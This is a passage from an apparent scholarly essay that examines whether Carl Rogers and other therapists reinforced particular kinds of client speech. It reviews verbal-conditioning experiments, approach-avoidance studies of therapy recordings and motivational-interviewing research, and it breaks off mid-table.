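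Rogers also had a reason to encourage Gloria's certainty. Before he met her, he had listed the changes he usually saw in clients, and one was that they recognise a greater capacity to make their own judgments. After the interview, he reported that she had become much more aware of hers. Her trust in her own judgment is close to the independence that Murray thought the therapist had encouraged in Bryan. The transcript is consistent with Rogers either noticing the change as it happened or helping to produce it by returning to that theme.

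Gloria herself felt some encouragement. Rogers asked what she wished he would say. She wanted him to tell her to be honest with her daughter and take the risk, but she didn't want to be responsible if the girl was upset. He told her that she knew very well what she would like to do, and then that she didn't sound so uncertain. Later she said that although he wasn't giving advice, she felt he was backing her. He replied that she had been telling him what she wanted, and that he believed in backing people in what they want to do.

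If Rogers would have backed any choice Gloria made equally, he was supporting her freedom to choose rather than honesty in particular. The film can't show how he would have responded if she had decided to keep lying, but it does show how he responded to each side of her dilemma. When she said she would never feel good about being accepted if she didn't take the risk, he put the point more forcefully, asking what use love was if it depended on a false picture of her. When she envied the sweet picture her children had of their father, he voiced the thought that their picture of her might have to be a little phony too, then added that this was probably too strong. These replies strengthened the case for honesty and softened the case against it, but two replies are far too few to establish a habit, and he also spent several replies on how risky and frightening honesty would be.

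When Gloria said she would like to have Rogers for a father, he told her that she seemed to him a pretty nice daughter. This was his most openly warm reply, and it was not a reflection. In a count of response types, it is one of the 69 numbered replies he made after she began to speak, or about 1.4%. A therapist could praise a client once in such an interview and still score over 98% for empathic responses, yet Gloria may have remembered the praise longer than anything else Rogers said.

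Rogers later called the reply thoroughly spontaneous, and there is no reason to doubt it. But almost immediately after the interview, he said he could recall no more than one or two statements or incidents from it, so he couldn't have known whether he favoured one kind of remark.

### Commentaries on single interviews

Other readers have disagreed about how much Rogers steered his clients. In *The Psychotherapy of Carl Rogers*, his long-time colleague Will Stillwell finds, mainly from films of initial interviews with four men, that Rogers mostly didn't evaluate what clients said and rarely interpreted it. Bowen was more critical in a 1996 casebook with the same title, edited by Farber, Brink and Raskin. She titled her commentary on Rogers' 1983 interview with a client called Jill "The Myth of Nondirectiveness". Zimring's chapter on Gloria, in the same casebook, concerns the effects of meeting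 only some of the conditions Rogers called necessary and sufficient.

A close reading of one interview can show which reply came just before the conversation changed course, which a percentage would hide. It can't show that Rogers responded differently to one kind of statement, because that requires comparing his replies to different kinds. Readers also tend to remember the replies that support their view. Someone who thinks Rogers steered will notice the slap in the father's face, while someone who thinks he didn't will notice how quickly he gave way over seeming perfect.

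### Did his replies favour the positive?

In 2007 Tomori and Bavelas coded whether therapists' replies were positive or negative, using the first 50 utterances from demonstration sessions by each of four experts. Rogers and Nathaniel Raskin represented client-centered therapy. Steve de Shazer and Insoo Kim Berg represented solution-focused therapy, which concentrates on what is already going well and what the client wants instead of the problem. Two analysts, who agreed closely, sorted the utterances into questions and formulations (paraphrases and similar responses to what the client had said), then rated each as positive, neutral or negative.

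The client-centered therapists used formulations almost exclusively. Their formulations were mostly negative and rarely neutral or positive. The solution-focused therapists also asked questions, and both their questions and their formulations were mostly positive.

This fits poorly with Miller's description of Rogers as reinforcing statements of positive self-regard. If Rogers had mainly picked out and repeated clients' kind remarks about themselves, his formulations would have been mostly positive. Here he and Raskin seem to have kept to the troubles their clients raised.

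A therapist whose formulations are mostly negative can still favor positive statements, if an even larger share of what the client said was negative. In the three invented sessions below, the therapist makes the same 50 formulations, 42 negative and 8 positive, and only the client's statements differ.

| Session | Negative statements | Taken up | Positive statements | Taken up | The therapist favoured |
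|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 42 (47%) | 10 | 8 (80%) | Positive statements |
| B | 84 | 42 (50%) | 16 | 8 (50%) | Neither |
| C | 70 | 42 (60%) | 30 | 8 (27%) | Negative statements |

In all three sessions, 84% of the formulations are negative. The therapist in session A nevertheless takes up positive statements far more readily than negative ones, and the client could learn that hopeful remarks get a response. Tomori and Bavelas counted types of response but did not measure whether those responses depended on what the client had said. To find out which session Rogers' work resembled, an analyst would have to code the client's statements too.

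An interview could plausibly start like session A or B, since most people begin by explaining what is wrong. Gloria spends almost all of her opening minutes on guilt, lying and fear for her daughter. A sample of early utterances also misses whatever the therapist does once the client becomes more hopeful. Rogers responds to Gloria's inner certainty at his 53rd numbered turn and praises her at his 57th.

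A run of negative formulations is compatible with Truax's finding that Rogers treated positive and negative feeling alike. Truax's raters scored qualities such as warmth, and a reply can be negative in content and very warm. For example, a client might find it a great relief to hear someone say kindly, "You feel that you've failed everyone."

### Do clients pick up the therapist's style?

Truax thought Rogers had favoured several classes of client speech, including speech similar to his own. *A mixed-method comparison of therapist and client language across four therapeutic approaches* (Qiu and Tay, 2022) examined a larger sample of 155 sessions from 38 therapist–client pairs. Forty of these were sessions of humanistic therapy, the family to which Rogers' method belongs, though they weren't specifically his. A computer program scored each speaker in each session from 0 to 100 for analytical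 language. The score rises with articles and prepositions and falls with pronouns, auxiliary verbs and negations. A high score means formal, structured speech, and a low score means casual storytelling.

Therapists averaged 13.1 and clients 8.5. Speakers averaged 13.2 in psychoanalytic sessions and 8.8 in humanistic ones, and the gap between therapist and client didn't differ significantly across approaches. Qiu and Tay conclude that when one speaker chooses a formal or informal style, the other often responds in a similar one.

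That may be true, but scores for whole sessions can't show it. If an analyst and his patient both speak formally, she may have picked it up from him, he may have adjusted to her, or psychoanalysis may attract people who already talk that way. A similar gap in every approach doesn't tell us which explanation is right. Qiu and Tay's model also groups the data by session, not by pair, although many sessions came from the same pairs. This probably makes the differences between approaches look more certain than they are.

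Even if clients adopt their therapists' style, the cause could be imitation rather than reinforcement. Separating the two would require a record of how the therapist responded each time the client sounded more like the therapist. Qiu and Tay's scores don't include that record, so they don't measure contingent response either.

The Gloria film would be a convenient place to look for selective reinforcement, because Gloria also had sessions with Fritz Perls, the Gestalt therapist, and Albert Ellis, who disputed his patients' irrational beliefs. *Development of the therapeutic language coding system (SICOLENTE)* tried its coding system on all three sessions. *Using Interpersonal Dimensions of Personality and Personality Pathology* studied moment-to-moment strains between Gloria and each therapist, and its videos, data and training materials are public. An analyst could sort Gloria's statements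 into those that express trust in her own judgment and those that express doubt, and compare how each therapist replied to the two kinds. The film contains only 65 of Rogers' replies. If they were split about equally between the two kinds, he would have to take up one kind roughly 24 percentage points more often than the other for chance to be an unlikely explanation.

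## Experiments on murmurs, agreement and paraphrase

Even a full count of Rogers' replies to Gloria couldn't show whether they made her trust her own judgment more, because she might have come to trust it more anyway. An experimenter can test whether a listener's responses have this kind of effect by deciding in advance which statements the listener will respond to. Suppose one group talks to a listener who murmurs whenever they mention themselves, and another to a listener who murmurs at random moments. If the experimenter assigned people to the groups at random and the first group talks about themselves more by the end, changes that would have happened anyway can't be the reason, since both groups were equally likely to change.

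Joel Greenspoon's 1955 experiment started most of this research. According to *The Effect of Response Class and Inter-Trial Activity on Verbal Operant Conditioning* (Dixon, 1966), Greenspoon asked people to say words in no particular order and murmured "mmm-hmm" after each plural noun. They said more plural nouns than a control group who heard no murmurs. He then interviewed them briefly and left out anyone who had noticed the connection. The result interested psychologists who studied therapy because a murmur is about the smallest response a listener can give, and Rogers murmured often.

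Other researchers easily got the same effect. In *Some observations on the reinforcement of verbal operants*, 15 psychology students at Harvard tested their fellow students, and 13 of 14 speakers said more plural nouns when the listener rewarded those words. The median increase was 95%. Half the experimenters said "mmm-hmm" or "good", while the other half wrote the word down where the speaker could see it, which worked about as well. One speaker thought it was bad to have a word written down, but he still said more plural nouns.

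In a second experiment in the same paper, the listener rewarded topics instead of grammar, murmuring after words to do with travel or after words for living things. The rewarded topic became more common for 14 of 16 speakers. Travel words did not increase when the listener rewarded words for living things, so the murmurs weren't just making people more talkative.

### Agreement in ordinary conversation

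William Verplanck wanted to know whether this would work in ordinary conversation. For *The Control Of The Content Of Conversation* (1955), he sent 17 students from a course on the psychology of learning to hold half-hour conversations with 24 people who didn't know they were in an experiment. Most were friends or roommates, though one was an uncle and one was a stranger. They talked about dates, vacations, Marxism, architecture and Liberace.

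With 17 of the speakers, the student said almost nothing for the first ten minutes and counted the speaker's statements of opinion. A statement counted as an opinion only if it began with a phrase such as "I think" or "I believe". For the next ten minutes, he responded to every opinion, either by agreeing ("You're right") or by paraphrasing it. For the last ten minutes, he either ignored the opinions or disagreed with all of them. With the other seven speakers, he agreed first, then stayed silent, then agreed again.

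| Speakers | First ten minutes | Second ten minutes | Third ten minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | No response: 32% opinions | Agreement or paraphrase: 56% | Silence or disagreement: 33% |
| 7 | Agreement: 57% opinions | Silence: 30% | Agreement: 60% |

The figures in the table are medians. All 24 speakers gave a larger share of opinions when the listener agreed or paraphrased, and 21 gave a smaller share when he stopped doing so or disagreed. They made about the same number of statements per minute throughout. The seven speakers in the second row provide the most persuasive evidence, because they went through the kind of reversal that Truax's recordings lacked.

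Paraphrase increased the share of opinions about as much as agreement did. The eight speakers who heard paraphrases roughly doubled their share of opinions, and the nine who heard agreement in the same part of the conversation increased theirs by about three quarters. A listener can paraphrase an opinion without endorsing it, so this result is directly relevant to reflection. The effect of paraphrase varied much more than that of agreement, with increases ranging from 5% to more than tenfold. Verplanck suspected that the students had paraphrased in many different ways.

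The speakers gave more opinions, but this doesn't mean that their opinions changed. Each student agreed with every opinion, so a speaker who was torn about Marxism got the same encouragement for praising it as for attacking it. To shift someone's view, a listener would presumably have to respond to one side more than the other, and Verplanck did not try this.

It is plausible that all 24 speakers changed as predicted if the effect was as large as the medians suggest. A typical speaker made about 55 statements in ten minutes. If each statement is independent, a speaker whose true share of opinions rose from 32% to 56% would fail to show an increase only about one time in 200. All 24 speakers would then show an increase in about 89% of experiments.

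The way the students counted is a better reason for doubt. They knew what Verplanck expected, and they had to decide on the spot what was an opinion while talking and disguising their tally marks as doodles. Only one of them made a tape. The periods weren't quite comparable either, because saying "That's so" after each opinion interrupts the speaker and affects where one statement ends and the next begins. Verplanck considered whether students had made up their data and rejected the idea "without hesitation", citing their earlier work and the consistency of the results.

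### Attempts to repeat Verplanck's experiment

Other psychologists had much more trouble. Azrin, Holz and colleagues (1973) reported several attempts in *The control of the content of conversation through reinforcement*, a reprint of their 1961 paper. Their co-author Israel Goldiamond had encouraged Truax, so the criticism came from inside the behavioural tradition. According to Kennedy (1967), in *A comparison of the reinforcing value of five stimuli conditions*, the first attempt followed Verplanck's method faithfully, but only two of 19 student experimenters managed to keep to the procedure. There was evidence that some students had invented part or all of their data.

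The team then had four experienced experimenters try the experiment, and none could complete it. When these experimenters didn't react to what the speakers said, all 12 speakers walked out within ten minutes. In 1962 Roger Ulrich, another member of the team, tried again with 151 students. About one in five followed the procedure to the end, and their data showed no significant effect.

In Verplanck's class, by contrast, 17 of 20 students completed at least one conversation. Training may explain some of the difference, since his students had already practised conditioning on rats and people. They could also ask "What did you say?" if a speaker slowed down in the opening period, although he reported that they rarely had to. It is still hard to see why 17 people would talk for ten minutes to a nearly silent friend if 12 others in much the same position all left.

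The invented data weaken Verplanck's reasons for ruling out cheating, because students who know the expected result can easily invent data consistent with it. This does not prove that his students cheated, but it makes his figures poor evidence of how strongly agreement affects conversation. Experiments in which the researcher recorded the conversation and counted the statements afterwards are more trustworthy.

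### Reflection as the reinforcer

Several of those experiments, which Kennedy reviewed, imitated a first counseling interview, and some used reflection as the reward. In 1963 Michael Merbaum compared three ways of responding when people described their own feelings: a neutral "mm-hmm", mild approval such as "good", and a direct restatement. Only restatement significantly increased such remarks. Two years later, Merbaum and Southwell found that restatements that interpreted or modified a remark increased people's statements about themselves more than literal restatements did. A therapist who adds a little to what the client said, as Rogers did when he told Kathy that she was aware of her fear, may therefore influence the client more than one who repeats it word for word.

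Other studies in Kennedy's review reported different results. In 1964, Adams and Frye found that reflection made people refer to themselves less, while "mm-hmm" and interpretations made them do so more. Powell found in the same year that reflection affected people's negative remarks about themselves but not their positive ones.

Irene Waskow's 1962 study comes closest to testing Rogers' early rule of responding to feelings rather than content. When the listener reflected content, people talked more about content, but reflecting feelings had no clear effect. Bryan's counselor could therefore have followed the rule without getting him to talk more about his feelings, although one study isn't enough to establish this.

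Kennedy then ran his own comparison. He told 72 women on a teacher-training course that they would be helping trainee counselors practise listening. Each woman talked about whatever she liked to one of three male listeners, who gave only one assigned response. For the first six minutes, he gave it at random moments, on average every 25 seconds. For the next six, he tried to give it every time she said "I", "my" or a similar word. For the last six, he went back to random moments. An assistant in the next room signalled to him with small lights hidden in a large plant behind the woman. The twelve women in the control group heard "mm-hmm", with a nod and a smile, at random moments throughout.

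| Listener's response | Average change in statements about oneself | Women who made more of them |
|---|---|---|
| Short paraphrase | +33% | 11 of 12 |
| "Mm-hmm" | +26% | 10 of 12 |
| "Good" | +15% | 8 of 12 |
| "Mm-hmm" with a nod and a smile | −5% | 5 of 12 |
| "I see" | −8% | 3 of 12 |
| Control | −9% | 2 of 12 |

Only paraphrase and the plain "mm-hmm" differed significantly from the control. Kennedy needed a control group because women who were left to talk gradually said less about themselves, so only comparing the second period with the first would have understated the listener's effect.

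The listener gave the same response in every period, so the main change was in which statements it followed. But he also gave it more often. Most women who heard one of the five responses made between 31 and 59 statements about themselves in six minutes, so a listener who caught them all would respond five to ten times a minute instead of two or three. More frequent responses might encourage any kind of talk, and Kennedy counted statements about the self without measuring them as a share of everything the women said. However, women who heard "I see" more often didn't talk about themselves more, perhaps because hearing it ten times in a minute is irritating.

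It is odd that the plain murmur did significantly better without a nod and smile, since a smile should have helped if women talked about themselves because they enjoyed the listener's warmth. But the ranking of responses is shaky. Only four women heard each response from each listener, and with one of the three listeners no response did clearly better than the others. The experiment is better evidence that paraphrase can increase this kind of talk than that some responses increase it more than others.

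Calvin King came closest to testing the kind of selection that matters for Rogers, in which a listener reflects one side of what a person says and leaves the other alone. For *Verbal Conditioning and Transfer Effects in an Interview Setting* (King, 1968), 60 students each gave three twenty-minute interviews about their families, dating, grades and other parts of college life. In the first interview, King only asked them to say more. In the second and third, he reflected one group's favourable remarks about themselves, another group's unfavourable remarks about themselves, and both kinds for a third group. He continued only to ask a control group to say more.

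| What King reflected | Favourable remarks: first interview | Favourable remarks: third interview | Unfavourable remarks: first interview | Unfavourable remarks: third interview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable remarks | 2.5 | 5.7 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| Unfavourable remarks | 2.9 | 3.8 | 1.9 | 5.1 |
| Both | 2.7 | 4.7 | 1.9 | 3.9 |
| Neither | 2.7 | 2.7 | 2.4 | 1.9 |

By the third interview, 66% of the remarks people made about themselves were favourable if King had reflected their favourable remarks, compared with 43% if he had reflected their unfavourable ones. He had neither praised nor criticised anybody. The main difference between the two groups was which remarks he had reflected, but someone who read only the transcripts might conclude that the first group liked themselves better.

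The students whose remarks King reflected evenly made nearly twice as many remarks about themselves in the third interview as in the first, but the favourable share of those remarks changed little, from 59% to 55%. Even-handed reflection can therefore turn the conversation toward the speaker while leaving the balance between two sides roughly as it was. A strict critic of therapy would count that shift toward the speaker as steering too, but most clients would probably accept it, since they came to talk about themselves.

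One weakness of King's experiment is its small numbers, only a few remarks in twenty minutes. Another is that King was both the interviewer and one of the coders. He coded the recordings in random order so that he wouldn't know which group he was hearing, and a second coder largely agreed with him. But his reflections were presumably audible on the tapes, so a coder who heard him repeat only the favourable remarks could guess the group.

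### Did speakers come to see themselves differently?

A person may talk more favourably about himself to one listener without thinking any better of himself. King checked for this with five questionnaires, which students completed before the first interview and after the last. Four measured how favourably the students saw themselves socially and as students, and none of these four showed a significant effect, whichever remarks King had reflected.

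The fifth questionnaire measured anxiety, which fell in all the interviewed groups, including the one that got no reflections. It did not fall among 15 students who took the questionnaires without being interviewed. Talking to an interested listener seems to have calmed people regardless of what he reflected, so an improvement after an interview is not enough to show that reflection itself helped.

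King's review of earlier research reports similar findings. In 1960 J. M. Rogers (not Carl Rogers) used nods and murmurs to get students to say more negative things about themselves, but their scores on tests of anxiety and emotional adjustment did not change. Rudolf Moos (1963) rewarded statements of independence or affection over four twenty-minute sessions. The effect lasted into a later session with the same interviewer but carried over only slightly, if at all, to a different one.

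In 1966 Karl Koenig rewarded students for negative statements about their academic abilities. He expected this to make them more anxious, but they became less anxious. He suggested that a friendly interview had made the topic somewhat less frightening, which is close to Bandura's account of extinction in therapy. But a thesis that Koenig supervised, Linneman's *Experimentally Induced "Awareness" And Change On Personality Measures Following Verbal Conditioning* (1971), found no change in anxiety.

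The other positive result came from hospital patients. Ullmann, Krasner and Collins (1961) nodded and murmured when patients used emotional words while telling stories. These patients were then rated as doing better in group therapy, while patients who heard a loud click or got no response did not improve significantly. This is the best evidence in King's review that a listener's selective responses can affect what people do elsewhere, though it doesn't show that the patients had come to see themselves differently.

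### Had the speakers worked out what the listener wanted?

The sharpest dispute about these experiments was over what people had noticed. Greenspoon thought that murmurs could change people's speech without their knowing it. Don Dulany and Charles Spielberger thought that people worked out what the listener wanted and went along with it, and that Greenspoon had missed this in his short interviews.

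Dulany repeated the plural-noun experiment. As Dixon reports, no participant could tell him that "mmm-hmm" followed plural nouns, but 34 thought he was studying how they associated words. Eleven of these believed that the murmur rewarded them for staying in the same category. Their use of plural nouns increased strongly, while that of the rest of the 34 increased moderately. People with no theory did no better than the control group.

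A participant can say more of the words being reinforced even if she is wrong about what the experimenter wants. Suppose she says "horses", hears a murmur, and decides that the experimenter likes farm animals. She will probably go on to say "pigs", "goats" and "chickens", which are all plural nouns. An interviewer who accepts only "you wanted plural nouns" as evidence of awareness will classify her as unaware, even though she was deliberately trying to please the experimenter.

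Spielberger and his student Levin questioned people at greater length. After the usual few questions, some people who seemed unaware had changed how they spoke. After more specific questions, they found a change only in people who were aware. Greenspoon replied that the long interviews had created the awareness they were meant to measure. If an experimenter asks whether you noticed when he said "mm-hmm", you may think back over what you said and find the pattern for the first time. This makes it hard to tell from a later interview whether someone was aware of the pattern during the experiment.

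Kennedy's results seem to favour Greenspoon. Of the women who noticed little or nothing, 61% talked about themselves more when the listener responded to such talk, compared with 67% of those who noticed somewhat more. But Kennedy asked only three general questions, so Spielberger could argue that the questions missed most of the women's awareness. A woman might also have thought, without mentioning it, that a trainee counselor would naturally want to hear about her.

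In *Unaware of where's awareness* (1962), Verplanck argued that psychologists were treating awareness as an explanation without saying how it controlled behaviour. If what people say they are doing can differ from what they do, their stated theories can't fully explain their behaviour. He asked students to sort picture cards into two piles and to state their rule aloud before placing each card. The correct rule was that cards with one main object went to the right and cards with several went to the left.

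One group heard "Right" for putting the card in the correct pile. Another heard it for stating the correct rule, wherever they put the card. To make the task harder, Verplanck later told both groups "Wrong" after 40% of their correct responses. Students rewarded for the rule then stated a correct rule on 94% of trials but placed only 77% of the cards correctly. Those rewarded for placement stated a correct rule on 48% of trials but placed 72% of the cards correctly. Verplanck concluded that he had separated the rules students stated from how they placed the cards.

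Chance explains the second result. A student with a wrong rule will still put about half the cards in the correct pile. If students placed every card correctly when they stated a correct rule, and half of them correctly on the remaining 52% of trials, they would get

$$48\% + \frac{52\%}{2} = 74\%$$

of the cards right, which is close to the 72% that they managed. Chance can't explain the first result, but those students had heard "Right" for the rule alone. If a student saw two main objects where Verplanck saw one, nobody corrected him. He could have followed his stated rule faithfully and still have put the card in the wrong pile. Dixon reports that Dulany showed in 1963 that Verplanck's finding was a statistical artifact.

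Dixon and Oakes (1965) made it harder for some people to form theories by giving them a complicated colour-naming task between trials. The distracted people changed their speech as much as those without the task. Among people without the task, those who could better describe what the experimenter had been rewarding also changed more, but this connection disappeared among the distracted people. This is better evidence for influence without awareness than Verplanck's cards, but it isn't decisive, because the colour task may also have made people forget theories they had held for a while.

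### What the dispute changes

Greenspoon thought a murmur directly strengthens a way of talking, as food strengthens a pigeon's habit of pecking at a disc, while Dulany thought people treat the murmur as a clue and choose to act on it. Some learning theorists would call only the first process reinforcement. Both count if reinforcement is anything that makes a behaviour more frequent, because in both cases the listener's response changed how people talked.

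The dispute therefore doesn't show that a selective listener has no influence on the speaker. Suppose a client notices that her therapist perks up whenever she says something insightful, and she starts producing insights to please him. She knows what she is doing, but he still influences what she talks about.

Her awareness does affect how free she is. Someone who has spotted the pattern can refuse to cooperate, and in one experiment that Kennedy describes, some people apparently did. Ekman, Krasner and Ullmann (1963) told half their subjects that the experimenter would say "mm-hmm" whenever they did what he was studying, which was using emotional words. People who believed he was studying their personal problems then used fewer emotional words, while those who believed he was measuring their empathy used more. Both groups had the same clue, but people seem to have resisted when they disliked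 what it implied about them.

Linneman also told his subjects about the reinforcement, and found that the more they knew, the more the rewarded statements increased. They were describing their academic abilities to a stranger and perhaps saw no reason to resist, but a therapy client might. If she thinks the therapist wants her to leave her husband, she may praise the marriage to spite him, or say what he wants to hear without being persuaded.

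If Dulany is right that influence depends on the client's theory about what the therapist wants, the therapist can ask her what she thinks he hopes to hear, and correct her if she is wrong. This would help much less if murmurs influenced her even without such a theory. It would also fail if she was right about his preferences, because he could deny them and still show them.

### From twenty minutes to a long therapy

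King's students had 40 minutes of selective reflection, and Moos's had 80 minutes of selective nods and murmurs. A client who sees a therapist every week for a year spends about 50 hours in sessions. The rewarded remarks in King's experiment were still increasing in the third interview, so his data don't show where they would have levelled off. They might have doubled again, or the students might have got used to his reflections and stopped responding to them.

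The experimenters were also far more selective than any therapist is likely to be. King tried to reflect every remark of the chosen kind and none of the other. In Truax's measurements, Rogers offered some warmth and empathy whatever the client said, but more for some kinds of remark than for others. None of these studies compared a listener who reflects 60% of one kind of remark and 50% of another with one who reflects both equally. The psychologist Leonard Krasner thought that occasional rewards, like those in ordinary conversation, were more effective than constant ones, but he was not comparing slight preferences with strong ones.

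The subject of the conversation may matter as well. A student loses nothing by saying more plural nouns or beginning more sentences with "I think". Verplanck guessed that people might be easier to influence when talking about something they felt deeply about, and that the effect would take much longer to fade. The opposite is at least as plausible, because someone who has hated her brother for years has many reasons to say so that have nothing to do with the listener.

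In the laboratory, the experimenter controls every response a person hears for half an hour, but a therapy client leaves after an hour and spends the rest of the week with people who want different things from her. If she has begun to speak more frankly in therapy and then speaks as frankly to her brother, he may be relieved or he may stop calling. His reaction could easily affect what she says next more than the therapist's murmurs did.

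## Recorded sessions of other therapists

Albert Bandura, one of the learning theorists who doubted that therapists could accept everything a client said, looked for selective responses in ordinary therapy. In 1960 he and two colleagues published a study of recorded sessions in which graduate students treated parents at a child guidance clinic. If a parent said that she couldn't stand her mother-in-law, for example, the therapist could approach this hostility with a response meant to draw out more of it, or avoid it with one meant to discourage it or change the subject. Caracena (1963), in *Verbal Reinforcement of Client Dependency in the Initial Stage of Psychotherapy*, reports that parents more often kept expressing hostility after approach than after avoidance.

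In *Hostility of Patients and Psychotherapists' Approach-Avoidance Responses in the Initial Stage*, Kopplin (1963) reported that therapists who expressed their own hostility directly, and those who sought approval less, were more likely to approach hostility in their patients. Therapists were also less inclined to approach hostility when they were the target, so a parent would get more encouragement to complain about a relative than about the therapist.

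Rogers, by contrast, had favoured clear, searching talk, according to Truax's ratings. Selective responding is therefore not unique to Rogers, but what therapists favour seems to vary widely.

### Hostility and dependency at Michigan State

Caracena and Kopplin were students at Michigan State University, where several researchers took up Bandura's method. Both used the same 72 recordings of first or second sessions from the university's counseling center, in which 30 therapists saw 60 students. Kopplin studied hostility, and Caracena studied dependency, a broad class that included asking for help, information or approval, and agreeing with other people. The coders classified each remark before listening to the next, so the client's answer couldn't influence how they classified the therapist's response.

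Schuldt (1964), in *Psychotherapists' Approach-Avoidance Responses and Clients' Expressions of Dependency*, followed clients for longer, taking five sessions from each of 16 successful therapies, spaced from beginning to end. The table shows how often clients stayed with a topic after the therapist approached or avoided it. It also includes figures, as reported by Kopplin, from a 1962 study of parents by Winder, Bandura and two others.

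| Study | Topic | Client continued after approach | Client continued after avoidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winder and others, 1962 | Hostility | 51% | 2% |
| Winder and others, 1962 | Dependency | 68% | 11% |
| Kopplin | Hostility | 72% | 27% |
| Kopplin | Dependency | 63% | 26% |
| Schuldt, start of therapy | Dependency | 59% | 14% |
| Schuldt, end of therapy | Dependency | 41% | 20% |

The difference is large. In 66 of the 69 interviews where Kopplin could make the comparison, clients continued expressing hostility more often after the therapist approached it than after the therapist avoided it. Lerman, another Michigan State student, found the same for hostility, dependency and sexual material. After an approach, clients were more likely to keep talking about sex if the therapist seemed less overtly interested in it, so a listener's obvious enthusiasm for a topic can apparently discourage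 people from discussing it.

None of these comparisons involves a neutral listener. Avoidance included disapproval, silence and changing the subject, and a client who drops a topic because the therapist has asked about something else is just being polite. Approach included reflection, along with approval, interpretation and questions, so a therapist who followed Rogers' instructions exactly would be counted as approaching every topic he reflected.

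The broad definition of dependency probably also inflates the figures. Agreeing with someone counted as dependency, so a client who answered an interpretation of her dependency with "Yes, I suppose that's true" could count as continuing the topic, even if she had nothing more to say about it.

### What the therapists preferred to hear

In Kopplin's sessions, the therapists approached 73% of dependent remarks but 55% of hostile ones. They approached hostile remarks less often when these were about the therapist (41%) than when they were about other people (60%). Schuldt found the opposite for dependency. In 14 of his 16 cases, the therapist approached it more readily when the client wanted something from the therapist than from somebody else. He suggested that therapists tend to have a strong need to look after people, which a client's request for help satisfies.

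A client at this center could thus have learned that her therapist responded more favourably to requests for help than to criticism. This matters for Rogers' theory because Schuldt describes the therapists as influenced mainly by Rogers and by Harry Stack Sullivan, a psychiatrist who emphasised personal relationships. They didn't profess learning theory and weren't trained to reward requests for help.

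Kopplin's more experienced therapists approached hostile remarks more often. The staff therapists approached 69% of them, the interns 59% and the beginners 44%. But even the staff, who had several years of practice, approached hostility toward others more often (75%) than hostility toward themselves (52%).

Training may do more than experience to keep therapists from avoiding personal criticism. Mitchell (1971), in *Relationship Between Therapist Response to Therapist-Relevant Client Expressions and Therapy Process*, describes a 1968 study by Varble that found the same avoidance in experienced therapists, but not in interns whose group supervision concentrated on how they handled clients' feelings about them. Therapists can perhaps correct a preference once someone points it out, though Varble's result covers one kind of remark and one group of interns.

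Therapists may need that help because they don't always notice this part of the conversation. Mitchell cites a study by Orlinsky and Howard in which therapists and their clients separately listed the topics of sessions that the therapists considered productive. Their lists agreed except that the clients reported talking about the therapist and the therapists did not.

The studies had conflicting results on whether avoidance drove clients away. Winder and his colleagues found that patients tended to stay in therapy when the therapist approached their dependency and to leave early when he avoided it. However, three of their therapists had only patients who left, so something else about those therapists may have been responsible. Neither Kopplin nor Caracena found a connection between approach and staying. But when Caracena asked therapists early in the research to rate how much they liked a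 client they had just seen, all but one of the clients they liked stayed, compared with half of those they disliked. The therapists' warmth may have had an effect that counting approach and avoidance didn't measure, or they may have tried harder to keep the clients they liked.

### Drawing out a topic and reinforcing it

If a therapist says "Tell me more about that," the client will usually say more about it. Caracena pointed out that the therapist has then elicited the topic, as a question elicits an answer, which is not yet evidence of reinforcement. Reinforcement would make the client more likely to bring up the topic later without a prompt, or to respond more reliably to the same prompt.

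In the Bryan case, Murray found that the number of approvals in a session correlated at 0.97 with the percentage of Bryan's statements that fell into the approved classes. He took this as a sign that approval had caused the percentage to rise. Caracena objected that the approvals also became more frequent as the therapy went on, so Bryan may just have been responding to more prompts.

To test for reinforcement itself, Caracena split each session into two parts and checked whether approach became more effective in the second part, and whether clients began to raise dependency more often themselves when the therapist had mostly approached it. Both measures moved slightly in the expected direction, but neither change was significant. Clients who had rarely raised dependency at first did so more later, and those who had raised it often did so less, regardless of how much the therapist approached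 it.

The test was weak because only two therapists avoided dependency more often than they approached it. Caracena mostly compared therapists who nearly always approached it with therapists who approached it fairly often. A single hour may also be too short to show an effect.

Schuldt's data cover whole therapies and are harder to reconcile with reinforcement. The therapists approached 73% of dependent remarks at the beginning, 83% at the highest point and 75% at the end, with no significant change. Over the same period, the share of opportunities on which clients raised dependency unprompted fell from 19% to 12%, though they should have raised it more often if approach were a reward. They also became less likely to continue the topic when the therapist approached it. Rogers had predicted that dependency would decline in client-centered therapy if the therapist accepted and understood it.

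Schuldt chose only successful cases, though, and therapists may judge a therapy successful partly because the client has become less dependent. He also had no comparable clients whose therapists ignored their dependency, and those clients' dependency might have fallen further. Still, these therapists encouraged clients to express dependency throughout therapy, and the clients did so less over time, so what a therapist encourages is a poor guide to what a client will talk about by the end.

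A therapist who only elicits topics still steers the client, because he decides what she talks about for the next few minutes. But the effect may end when he stops prompting. He would need a more lasting influence to change what she talks about at home or decides to do.

### Counselors who mean to steer

Motivational interviewing is meant to have such an influence. The counselor tries to draw out change talk (a client's statements in favour of a change) and to soften sustain talk (statements in favour of staying as they are). William Miller and his colleague Rose proposed that the counselor's responses might increase change talk, which would then lead to a change in behaviour.

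Miller (2012), in *Equipoise and Equanimity in Motivational Interviewing*, says talking should matter because people who argue for a position tend to move toward it, provided that they care about the issue and don't feel forced. He draws on Leon Festinger's work on cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding beliefs that conflict with what one says or does, and on Daryl Bem's theory that people learn what they think partly by hearing what they say. This doesn't always happen. King's reflections in his interviews changed what students said about themselves but apparently not how they saw themselves. However, the students weren't trying to make a decision, unlike someone wondering whether to give up smoking.

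Dobber, Snaterse and colleagues (2021), in *Active Ingredients and Mechanisms of Change in Motivational Interviewing for Smoking Cessation*, coded 109 telephone sessions in which four coaches spoke to 24 Dutch heart patients about smoking. In one session, a woman who had quit three months earlier began by talking about her holidays. The coach brought the conversation back to smoking and asked how important it was to her not to smoke, on a scale from 1 to 10. She thought 7, 8 or 9. When the coach asked for her main reasons for choosing such a high number, she talked about why she had quit. If the coach had asked why she hadn't said 10, she would probably have talked about what she missed.

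Another patient said a cigarette had been a pal to her when she was under stress. The coach reflected this sympathetically, then explained what nicotine does to blood vessels and stressed that the decision was hers. She replied that the cigarette had been a friend in her mind but not to her body, and the coach compared it to a bad friend. The coach had accepted her way of seeing cigarettes and then used it to argue against them.

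Dobber and colleagues then calculated what patients said immediately after each kind of response.

| Coach's response | Change talk next | Sustain talk next | Neutral talk next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflection about quitting | 76% | 5% | 20% |
| Question about quitting | 66% | 5% | 29% |
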